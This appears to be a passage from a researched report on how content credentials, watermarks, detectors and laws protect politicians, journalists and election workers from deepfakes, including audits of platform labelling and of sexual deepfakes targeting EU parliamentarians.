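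C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* recommends using a separate specification, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), to add a person or an office to the record. The election office uses its own key to sign a list of the assertions it stands behind. This signed list, called an identity assertion, becomes part of the record before the editing program signs the whole record. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* recommends interpreting the office's signature as a sign that the office authorised the video or actively helped make it. Pickett could therefore sign a video that her staff filmed and edited.

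The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* describes two ways to prove the signer's identity. An organisation can use its own certificate, much as the camera does. An individual can use a service that collects and verifies evidence of who they are. But anyone can set up such a service and vouch for any name they like, so the initiative's software trusts only services on an approved list.

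Even when a certificate is honest, voters need to know which name to expect on it. Someone could register a company with a name very close to the election office's and sign videos as that company. C2PA's specification lets viewing software keep a private "address book" of signers. This would suit a local newsroom, whose editor could get the election office's certificate in person and add it.

### The UK government's trial

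The UK government announced a trial of Content Credentials on 6 October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Its communications staff planned to attach credentials to some of the government's digital content over the following weeks. Anyone can check a file with a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect, which shows who created it, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

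According to the announcement, people will be able to confirm that content "has not been misleadingly altered". A hash can't fully confirm this because it detects any change made after signing, including harmless compression, without showing whether the change is misleading. It also can't detect a misleading edit that an official made before signing.

A bigger practical difficulty is that the public mostly sees government videos on social media, where platforms may remove the record. Inspect would then show no record for a genuine government video, just as it would for a fake. The government did not explain how it would judge the trial. One useful measure would be the share of its posts that still had a readable record after being downloaded.

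### What platforms and cameras keep

Most audits of platforms have tested whether they notice the marks on AI-generated files, not whether they preserve records on genuine ones. In March 2026, a journalist at Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. All five had promised to label synthetic content. These are the shares they labelled, from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*:

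| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Platforms miss some marks partly because companies write them in different ways. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't read the field Meta uses. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA records but missed Google's. An earlier audit by Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts (33%), so platforms may have improved a little.

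In a later audit, described in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded test files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard marks and commonly removed the marks afterwards. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts found already circulating in areas of high risk to society. The lower figure is more relevant to elections, because a hoaxer is unlikely to upload a file with its marks intact.

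According to the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record of its origin to eight platforms, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this.

Platforms can also label genuine media as AI-generated by mistake. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal such a label. A candidate whose real photograph is mislabeled on another platform might have no formal way to correct the label.

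Support for genuine footage is growing slowly. In 2024, YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" notice for videos with suitable C2PA records. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) explains that viewers find the notice by expanding the description. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should focus on "fingerprinting real media", according to *Dream machine* (2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations.

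Camera makers have gone further than platforms in adopting signed records. Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, and most major manufacturers supported the standard by late 2025. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photographs taken with its own camera app. In 2025, Sony released the first camcorder that could sign video, according to *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a report on a broadcasters' conference in Tokyo.

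Besides the camera, a broadcaster's editing software, video servers and encoders all need to support the signed records. Premiere can handle them, but specialised news-editing programs can't, 小寺 writes. Until all the tools support them, a station such as RTÉ can sign the finished bulletin, but viewers may not be able to trace it back to the original footage.

### Watermarks and the companies' own checkers

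A watermark is harder to remove than a signed record because it is part of the picture or sound. In a simple version, the generator assigns each pixel a secret +1 or −1 and adds that number to the pixel's brightness, which has 256 possible levels. To check for the watermark, software multiplies each pixel's brightness by its assigned number and adds up the results.

In an image of a million pixels, the watermark adds 1,000,000 to the total. If the pixels' brightness varies randomly with a standard deviation of 50, the picture itself gives the total a standard deviation of about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000. The watermark therefore stands out by 20 standard deviations, although nobody can see it. Cropping the image to 1% of its area leaves only 10,000 pixels and reduces the margin to two standard deviations, which is too little to rely on.

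Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated, but they also weaken as people alter the file. Four companies now have public checkers, which EBU (2026) (the European Broadcasting Union) compared:

| Checker | What it reads | A known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its SynthID watermark and C2PA records | Missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image |
| OpenAI | SynthID and C2PA records on OpenAI's output | Does not accept video |
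| Meta | Its Content Seal watermark | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| TikTok | Watermarks and C2PA records from ByteDance's tools | Cannot recognise other companies' generators |

TikTok's checker is free and works without an account, but Закон і Бізнес reports that it reads only the hidden marks left by editing tools from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, such as CapCut and Dreamina. If a voter uploads a deepfake of Pickett made with another company's tools and the checker finds nothing, that result shows only that the file has no readable ByteDance mark. All four checkers together would still miss a fake from a generator that leaves no marks.

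Some companies rely heavily on records that platforms remove. In the *Drowning in AI Slop* test files, images and videos from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had C2PA records but no SynthID or visible watermark. If a platform stripped the record, none of the marks the researchers checked for would remain.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their systems generate, and to make this material detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Older systems had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies don't have to mark material that was in circulation before August. Fines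 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

A voluntary code of practice, published in June, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Under the code, companies use at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that one may survive if the other fails. The European Commission (2026) exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. If a campaign uses AI to clean up the audio of a real speech, the recording might therefore carry no mark, depending on how much the tool changes.

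Article 50(4) also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it visibly. Hoaxers have a strong reason to ignore this rule, though honest campaigns can follow it easily. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* notes that the machine-readable marks record how content originated and not who made it, so they don't help identify hoaxers either.

In *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Paul Friedl argues that the code pays too little attention to malicious users. They can strip the marks or choose a system that doesn't add any, and free public checkers let them test whether they have succeeded. Forensic detection may then be the only defence left, yet the code makes it optional. Friedl accepts that forensic tools are currently less reliable than marks. Marks can identify most synthetic media made without intent to deceive,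 but a general-purpose detector has at least some chance of catching a fake whose maker removed them.

Broadcasters, by contrast, told the Commission in June that its draft definition of a deepfake was so broad that they would have to label trusted programmes, according to the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). If an RTÉ bulletin got the same label as the Connolly video because of a routine edit, viewers would learn very little from it.

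The Commission's election guidelines recommend that a label stay attached to content when someone shares it on the same platform (*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026)). The recommendation would not cover a labelled video that someone downloaded from YouTube and posted on Facebook.

### Using signed originals with detectors

Signed recordings are good material for a person-specific detector's reference set. If Pickett's staff film her speeches with a signing camera and add time stamps, an analyst can confirm that the clips existed before a suspected fake appeared. The analyst should use the camera originals, because a finished campaign video could contain synthetic footage and still have a valid signature. Like any reference recordings, signed ones still need to come from varied settings.

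A signed original is most persuasive against lip-sync fakes, because they start from real footage. If a forger alters Pickett's speech about school buses, she can publish the signed original and let people compare the two. An invented event has no original. Catherine Connolly never announced that she was withdrawing from the presidential race, so she could only have signed a denial. Her signature would still have helped newsrooms confirm that the denial was real.

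General-purpose detectors remain necessary because most files have no record. Signatures could reduce their workload, but only slightly at first. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10 million uploads were fake, and the detector caught 90% of fakes with a 1% false alarm rate. If a fifth of the genuine uploads had trustworthy camera records and the platform skipped them, the number of wrong flags would fall from 99,990 to 79,992, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.1%. The platform would also need to stop hoaxers from getting their fakes skipped by filming them on a screen.

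Credentials do little to protect against fake private calls. C2PA added support for live video streams in December 2025, so a broadcaster could sign a debate as it happens. But credentials would not help a foreign minister who gets a voicemail from a fake Marco Rubio unless officials signed all their real voicemails and the minister knew to expect a signature.

### The liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a report misinformation won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

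The video result is reassuring, but it predates today's video generators. People who have since seen convincing synthetic politicians may find it easier to believe that a real clip is fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* found growing suspicion of genuine recordings, which is consistent with this possibility, but it did not test politicians' denials.

Denials don't always work outside experiments either. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording as an AI fake, arguing that samples of his voice were easy to get. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that the public responded to his post with less trust and more uncertainty than it did to an actual deepfake. One commenter told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake his voice.

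Would signed records make such denials harder? They would if the damaging recording had one. A journalist who films Pickett losing her temper on a signing camera could show when the camera captured the clip and that nobody had altered it since. But the most embarrassing footage often comes from bystanders, and few of their phones sign video. Once Pickett signs all her official recordings, she can also point to the missing signature as a reason to doubt a bystander's clip. This would be a bad argument, because a missing record is not evidence either way, but it might sound convincing to voters who had learned to look for signatures. Schiff and colleagues' experiments did not cover this situation. (Signing everything is not a simple solution, since a record can expose a witness or a journalist's source.)

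Newsrooms and platforms can weaken the argument by calling unsigned files "unverified" and never "suspicious". They can also check a bystander's clip in other ways, such as looking for a recording from another angle.

Signatures also help little when people distrust the signer. In January 2019, a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months, prompted an attempted coup. Soldiers believed the video was fake, but the president later confirmed it was real, according to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021). A signature from the president's office would have shown that the office vouched for the video, but the soldiers might have expected the office to vouch for a fake as well.

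### Marking the speech itself

Several researchers have tried to make bystanders' recordings verifiable by putting the mark in the room where a speech is given, instead of in the camera. Anyone who films the speech then records the mark too, whatever phone they use.

In *WordSig*, Critch (2022) proposed that speakers sign their words with a stream of QR codes shown on camera. A viewer can scan the codes and compare the signed words with the soundtrack, without relying on whoever published the video. If someone changed "8 p.m." to "6 p.m.", the codes would not match the new audio. The main weakness is that a forger can crop out a visible code or film a fake without one.

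Light is harder to crop out because it falls on the speaker's face. In 2003, *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* suggested letting the sound of a conversation control some of the lamps in the room, so that the picture would contain evidence of the soundtrack. The idea was partly to reassure people in police interviews that nobody could later replace their words.

*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) makes the signal invisible to people. Ordinary cameras record 30 to 60 frames per second, and a video can capture changes in the light only up to half that rate. At 30 frames per second, that is 15 changes a second, slow enough for people to notice a flicker in brightness. The researchers therefore varied the mix of colours in the white light in a way that camera sensors register but people don't see. A prototype worked with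 several consumer cameras. The signal can reveal that a video was not filmed where its maker claims.

VeriLight, which Schwartz and colleagues introduced in 2025, is better suited to political speeches. It projects faintly changing light that carries a protected summary of the speaker's identity and facial movements. Software can later compare this summary with the face in any copy of the video. Replacing the speaker's face or altering her lip movements should cause a mismatch. In its designers' tests, VeriLight had an AUC of at least 99%. The method could catch the lip-sync fakes that person-specific detectors such as MOTIF often miss.

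VeriLight needs special lighting equipment. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) proposes a cheaper alternative, an unpowered badge made of two finely patterned layers. When the camera moves, the layers shift relative to each other and produce a moving pattern that follows the laws of optics. A video generator that only imitates the look of the badge should get this movement wrong. But a lip-sync fake made from real footage would keep the badge and its correct pattern, so the badge is more useful against wholly generated videos.

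All these methods depend on someone preparing the speaker or the room, so they can protect a debate or a press conference but not a remark that somebody overhears in a car park. They also often leave the official in control. If Pickett normally speaks under coded lights, she could switch them off before saying something she might want to deny. For a debate, it would be safer for the broadcaster or the election office to run the lights and keep the keys.

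## Who gets protected and who bears the costs

Coded lights, signing cameras and reference sets all take preparation, which is easier for a prime minister's office than for a town council candidate. A platform or government that can't prepare for everyone has to choose whom to protect first.

### The case for a short list

It makes sense to start with a few dozen national leaders. A fake speech by a head of government could move markets or set off a diplomatic crisis within hours. Leaders have years of varied footage in public archives, so engineers can assemble a good reference set for each. Their press officers can answer an alert at any hour. A short list also produces fewer false matches.

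Counts of publicly reported fakes support this choice. Over two years, Cybernews, a technology news site, recorded 156 deepfake incidents involving serving US officials. According to Compare the Cloud's *156 deepfakes of serving US officials recorded in two years*, only 23 of the 602 officials in the study were targeted. Donald Trump accounted for 90 incidents, Marco Rubio for 13 and JD Vance for 12, so a list of those three names would have covered 74% of the total.

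But such counts overrepresent famous people. Reporters notice a fake of the president, while a fake of a county clerk may circulate in one Facebook group without researchers ever seeing it. Cybernews also looked only at people in office, which left out challengers and journalists.

The count of deepfakes is much higher when pornography is included. In 2024, researchers found more than 35,000 instances of deepfake pornography depicting 26 members of Congress, according to the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*. That is over 200 times the Cybernews total, so Cybernews must have left out nearly all such material or counted it differently.

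### People the list leaves out

The Connolly video impersonated two journalists as well as a candidate, and journalists are regular targets. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* identified 58 incidents in Europe between 2022 and 2026 in which somebody used AI to obstruct or intimidate them. In 17 of these, scammers exploited a journalist's reputation. In one, a fake advertisement for an investment platform featured Gabriel Mellqvist, who covers financial news in Sweden. The incidents come from a database that relies on journalists' own reports, so the real number is probably higher.

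There is less footage of local candidates and election workers than of ministers, and they often have no staff. Joan Pickett, the invented candidate for mayor, could fix the lack of footage by recording ten clips of herself, but she would still need somebody to watch for alerts and argue with platforms. A council candidate would have less influence with platforms than an MP, and even an MP can struggle to persuade them. George Freeman, the British MP in the fake defection video, said that Meta did not consider the video a breach of its rules, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections*.

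### An audit of European parliaments

The broadest count of targeted politicians covers sexual deepfakes. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for the names of 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of all 27 EU countries. The searches ran over five days in July and used custom Google search engines to cover 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs of women. Shultz did not download any images.

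Shultz sorted the valid hits by what they showed. Some led to a fake that was still online. Others led to a "gateway", a page that puts a politician's biography and portrait beside a link to a nudifier. Nudifiers are apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The rest of the hits included requests for fakes and leftover search results for pages that no longer worked.

The audit linked 138 women and nine men to such material. Shultz gives this as one in 14 women and one in 500 men, although the totals imply about one man in 440. After adjusting for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, Shultz found that women's odds of being linked to it were 33 times men's. Because the count includes only nine men, the true ratio could easily be half or double that, but even half would be a large gap.

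The researchers could not find fakes of most of the 147 politicians online. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, reports that the search led directly to fake sexual images or videos in 38 cases. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search results. A gateway page invites visitors to make a fake, but it is not evidence that anyone has made one.

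The search could also miss many images, including any posted without the politician's name, shared in a private chat or made at home and never uploaded. Namesakes, on the other hand, could inflate the count. Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers. That rate is about the same as the share of women the audit flagged, so the audit's result depends on having removed namesakes correctly. The test produced no other hits, which suggests that the websites do not generate pages for any name.

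In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, repeated the exercise for the European Parliament:

| | National parliaments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians searched for | 5,872 | 720 |
| Websites searched | 160 | 200 |
| Women linked to the material | 138 (one in 14) | 46 (about one in six) |
| Men linked to the material | 9 | 4 |
| Fakes found online | 38 cases | 8 politicians, all women |

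The higher rate in the European Parliament may partly reflect the longer list of websites.

In the first audit, female ministers and party leaders were substantially more exposed than other women in parliament, which gives some support to protecting prominent people first. But a list based on seniority alone would include many men who face almost no risk of this particular abuse.

### Laws and seized websites

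Exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes. Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement, since most such laws only take effect after a victim finds the fake and complains. Shultz's earlier article, also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, had instead reported lower exposure in countries with explicit laws, based on preliminary results for about 2,200 politicians in eight democracies. In those results, seniority did little to predict exposure.

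The later audit covers more politicians and many more websites, so it deserves more weight. But neither study can show what effect a law has. A parliament may pass one because its members have already become targets. Italy created its offence only in October 2025, and older images could still be online. A national law is also hard to enforce against a website run from another continent.

Closing websites had a clearer effect. Shortly before Shultz published the audit, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight of the domains, ending the exposure of 19 politicians. The benefit was incomplete because search results can outlast the pages they point to. More than a month after authorities seized CFake, a large host of sexual deepfakes, Google still returned 47 records from it. Nearly four months after the seizure, Shultz and colleagues found CFake results for ten members of the European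 Parliament.

### Material that likeness searches miss

YouTube and TikTok search only their own uploads, so their likeness detection would not have found anything on the websites in these audits, even for people who had enrolled. Shultz and colleagues describe these sites as small and often based outside the EU. Gateway pages are even harder for likeness detection to catch, because there is no fake to detect until a visitor makes one.

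Google owns YouTube and runs the search engine that still listed the CFake pages. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop all results for a domain automatically once authorities seize it. This would help every woman named on the site, whether or not she had enrolled, without requiring a face scan.

Identifying an image as synthetic would not undo much of the damage, because people who share a fake nude may already know that it is fake. Anneliese Dodds, a British MP, told PoliticsHome about a sexually explicit deepfake of an anti-corruption activist in Montenegro, which some politicians then used to discredit the activist. She held no office, so a list of officials would not have included her.

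Some women respond to such abuse by leaving politics or never entering it. Shultz and colleagues cite HateAid research finding that 22% of women in politics affected by digital violence had considered withdrawing completely. Genuine recordings can have the same effect, and a synthesis detector would be right not to flag them. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a legislative race in Virginia after a Republican operative shared genuine recordings of sexually explicit livestreams with a newspaper. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that young women later told Gibson they were discouraged from running.

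### Does open enrolment make the system fair?

YouTube opened likeness detection to all adults, which answered the complaint that only celebrities could use it. Where the service is available, Pickett now gets the same scan as a senator, though it takes her more effort.

She has to give Google a government ID and a video of her face. YouTube keeps the video, her legal name and her template for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she withdraws or deletes her account. Details from her ID stay in her payments profile until she deletes them. YouTube uses her template to improve its models only if she agrees. These terms may be acceptable to a candidate who already appears on posters, but a journalist hiding from a hostile government has more to lose from another file that connects her face to her name.

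Pickett then has to review the matches. At two minutes each, 300 matches during a campaign would take ten hours. A minister can give this job to an aide, while she would have to do it after canvassing. If somebody is targeting her with sexual or violent fakes, she also has to look at them or ask a friend to.

Protecting enrolled people also places a burden on people who never enrol. To find Pickett, the software has to scan every face in a new upload, including those of children and passers-by. YouTube says that it immediately discards data on faces that don't match an enrolled person and that it can't identify anyone who isn't enrolled. It relies on consent to process enrolled people's data and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else's. Under European data protection law, "legitimate interests" allow a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people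 concerned.

European law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. A dispute over these scans could therefore depend on whether comparing a passer-by's face with a list of templates, and finding no match, counts as identifying her. YouTube says this is not facial recognition of her. She would probably agree that a momentary scan does her little harm, but nobody asked her, and she gets no protection from deepfakes in return.

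Letting more people enrol makes it more likely that a woman who resembles a politician will have to defend a video of herself, though it does not increase the number of bystanders scanned.

The bigger worry is that such a system could be used to search for people who never agreed to it. YouTube can identify only enrolled people because only they have templates, but the company controls the list of templates. If a government wanted to find a dissident in new uploads, YouTube could do it with the existing technology by adding one template. The ID check and the consent requirement prevent this, so the protection depends on who can change those rules.

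### Unequal errors

Even when people have equal access to detectors, the false alarm rate can be much higher for some groups than for others, according to *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026). The paper suggests that models may use features such as skin texture as indirect clues to whether an image is fake. If so, a detector could label a candidate's genuine videos as fake because of her skin.

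*FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of videos balanced across demographic groups, includes a simple measure of this problem. It adds up the differences between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate:

disparity = Σ |group's false alarm rate − overall false alarm rate|

Suppose three equally large groups have false alarm rates of 2%, 4% and 12%. The overall rate is 6%, and the disparity, which adds up each group's distance from that rate, is 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 percentage points. A lower disparity is fairer, but it doesn't mean the detector is accurate, because a detector that flagged every genuine video would have a disparity of zero.

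PG-FDD shows why buyers should ask for both numbers. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that its designers trained it with a penalty for unfairness. It still flagged almost every genuine video in the Purdue benchmark as fake.

Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* that attempts to make detectors fairer often make them less accurate, and they report a method that avoids this trade-off. *Intersectional Invariant Learning* makes a similar claim, based on more than a million images and six groups that combine gender and skin tone. Its detector had a false alarm rate below 2.5% and the smallest gap between groups of any method in the comparison. This is an improvement, but a rate of 2.5% would still be far too high for scanning a whole platform.

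Results by race and age are harder to interpret. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), detectors were 81.6% accurate on faces that software classified as African American, compared with 87.6% on white faces and 88.9% on Asian ones. Accuracy for women and men differed by less than a percentage point. But 81.6% matches 31 correct answers out of 38, and if the group was that small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 66% to 92%. Accuracy was 94.1% for people in their sixties and 80.0% for people over 70, a difference that also looks more like chance than an effect of age.

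Better data on how detectors perform across age groups would be useful, since many politicians are over 60. According to *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025), public deepfake collections lack the labels needed to study such differences properly. On race, Trinh and Liu (2021) found sizable performance gaps between groups in three popular detectors and noted that the training data consisted overwhelmingly of white faces.

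Face matching has also made unequal errors. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak point out that early facial recognition systems misidentified people of colour disproportionately often. In the earlier platform-wide search example, each enrolled person got an average of ten false matches. If the software made ten times as many false matches for faces like Pickett's, her list would include about 100 strangers. Neither YouTube nor TikTok appears to have published error rates by group.

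A person-specific detector can avoid part of this problem. Pickett's staff set the threshold from her own genuine footage, so they can aim for the same false alarm rate whatever her skin tone or accent. The detector could still miss a larger share of fakes of her than of other people. CUPID, which relies on skin texture, did much worse than MOTIF on Korean speakers.

### Languages and newsrooms with few resources

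The human rights group WITNESS has seen these weaknesses in real cases through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. A video of a Ghanaian politician was hard to analyse because of heavy compression and his darker skin, anlen and Wojciak report. In another case, experts struggled to check a conversation from Sudan because their tool could not process the local language.

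Cases in 2025 exposed similar gaps for Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, explain that detectors had been trained on too little material in these languages. The experts often did not know the languages either, so they could not tell when a tool was wrong. A linguist and native Spanish speaker helped confirm, from rhythm and grammar, that a supposed recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales was genuine.

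These cases reveal detector failures that an English-language benchmark would miss. People sent them in because they were difficult, so they can't show how often detectors fail in each language.

Person-specific methods helped in some of the Bolivian cases but not for everyone. To check a recording of the businessman Marcelo Claure, one team cloned his voice and compared the clone with the questioned file. This takes specialist skills and plenty of genuine speech. In Venezuela, experts could not use a tool that needed reference samples to help a local journalist, because too few public recordings of the journalist existed. Letting people enrol solves this only if they enrol before they need help.

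Free public tools are a risky substitute. Journalists in Mexico tested an original photograph and a deepfake with several of them and got conflicting results, including one that flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, reached a firm conclusion about the deepfake. Many small newsrooms cannot afford paid services that offer such tools, and some providers raise their prices once they have enough users. One fact-checker could not use a voice tool because it required programming in Python.

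### Records that expose a source

Signed records create a different risk for people who film wrongdoing. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report WITNESS launched in July 2026, describes seven scenarios in which provenance systems could help someone identify or track people.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes an example about a documentary maker whose editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. When she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file still includes her name.

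The scenario is hypothetical, and C2PA doesn't require a record to name a person. The danger comes from optional identity data and careless default settings, and could also come from the law. A government could make journalists register before their work can carry a verified record, which WITNESS notes would require no change to the specification. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews ways to connect commercial and government identity systems to the standard, so such a link is technically plausible. Viewers also face some risk, because checking a file can leave a trace of who looked at it.

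Engineers can reduce these risks. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. The agency does not want to be able to identify her, because a government could then force it to disclose her name. Paquin discusses options ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity.

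An official who digitally signs every speech faces almost no risk from being identified, since everyone already knows who is speaking. But if voters come to expect signatures, a bystander with damaging footage may have to choose between being believed and staying anonymous.

### Ways to extend protection

Public money could pay for subscriptions to commercial detectors, but this would mostly buy tools that work best on English speech and light-skinned faces. Funding recordings in languages such as Khmer, and tests that report errors by group, would help more people over time, but it would not help a candidate with an election next month.

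Political parties could act faster. They know their candidates, and a national office could enrol hundreds of them and have one team review matches. But this would not protect independents such as Catherine Connolly. Journalists and election workers would also need another source of protection.

An election commission could treat all candidates equally. At 15 minutes of staff time each, enrolling the roughly 25,000 candidates in the UK's May 2026 elections would have taken about 6,250 hours, or nearly a year's work for four people. The commission could enroll only candidates who wanted the service and delete their templates after the vote. In a country where the government controls the election commission, opposition candidates would have good reason to refuse.

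A shared detection desk like WITNESS's can help people who never enrolled anywhere. It also has human experts review the software's results before they reach the public. When the Force's detector wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president as fake, the experts caught the error. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists unreliable tools and hard-to-interpret results as reasons for setting up the Force. A few specialists can't examine every suspicious clip on the night before an election, but a national desk could keep local linguists on call and give priority to files that might affect a vote or endanger somebody.

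Legal rights could protect everyone without requiring a face scan. Castellanos and Santos (2026), in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, propose protecting people from having their face, voice or identity used in fabricated content. They add that no government or company should gain the power to define what is real, and that new rules should not place extra burdens of proof on the people least able to meet them. Both conditions matter for satire and for bystanders' footage of politicians.

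Existing laws leave large gaps. Emily Darlington, a British MP, told PoliticsHome that MPs had "no protection" against people making deepfakes of them, because the Online Safety Act does not cover elections and the Electoral Commission does not really have a remit online. Full Fact wants Parliament to update the offence of making false statements about candidates.

Rules on sexual deepfakes are stricter. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks such as gender-based violence, but smaller websites mainly have to respond to reports. Shultz and colleagues argue that data protection law already forbids sexual deepfakes of identifiable politicians. That law is hard to enforce when a website's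 operators are anonymous or abroad.

The EU has also started to target the tools that make deepfakes. Heinz (2026), in *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?*, reports that the European Parliament and Council banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently to know whether it works. According to Rochel, 119 members of the European Parliament warned in an open letter before that date that a ban protects nobody unless authorities enforce it.

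A 48-hour removal deadline is useful against an image that might otherwise stay online for years. But if a fake resignation is posted two days before a vote, the deadline could expire after the polls close. Shorter deadlines would help candidates but give platforms less time to recognise satire or genuine footage.

In both cases, the victim usually has to find the fake before the deadline starts to run. Shultz and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators act on their own initiative and that app stores, payment companies and web hosts take some responsibility for the services they support. A payment company that stopped serving a nudifier would protect women without needing to know who they are.
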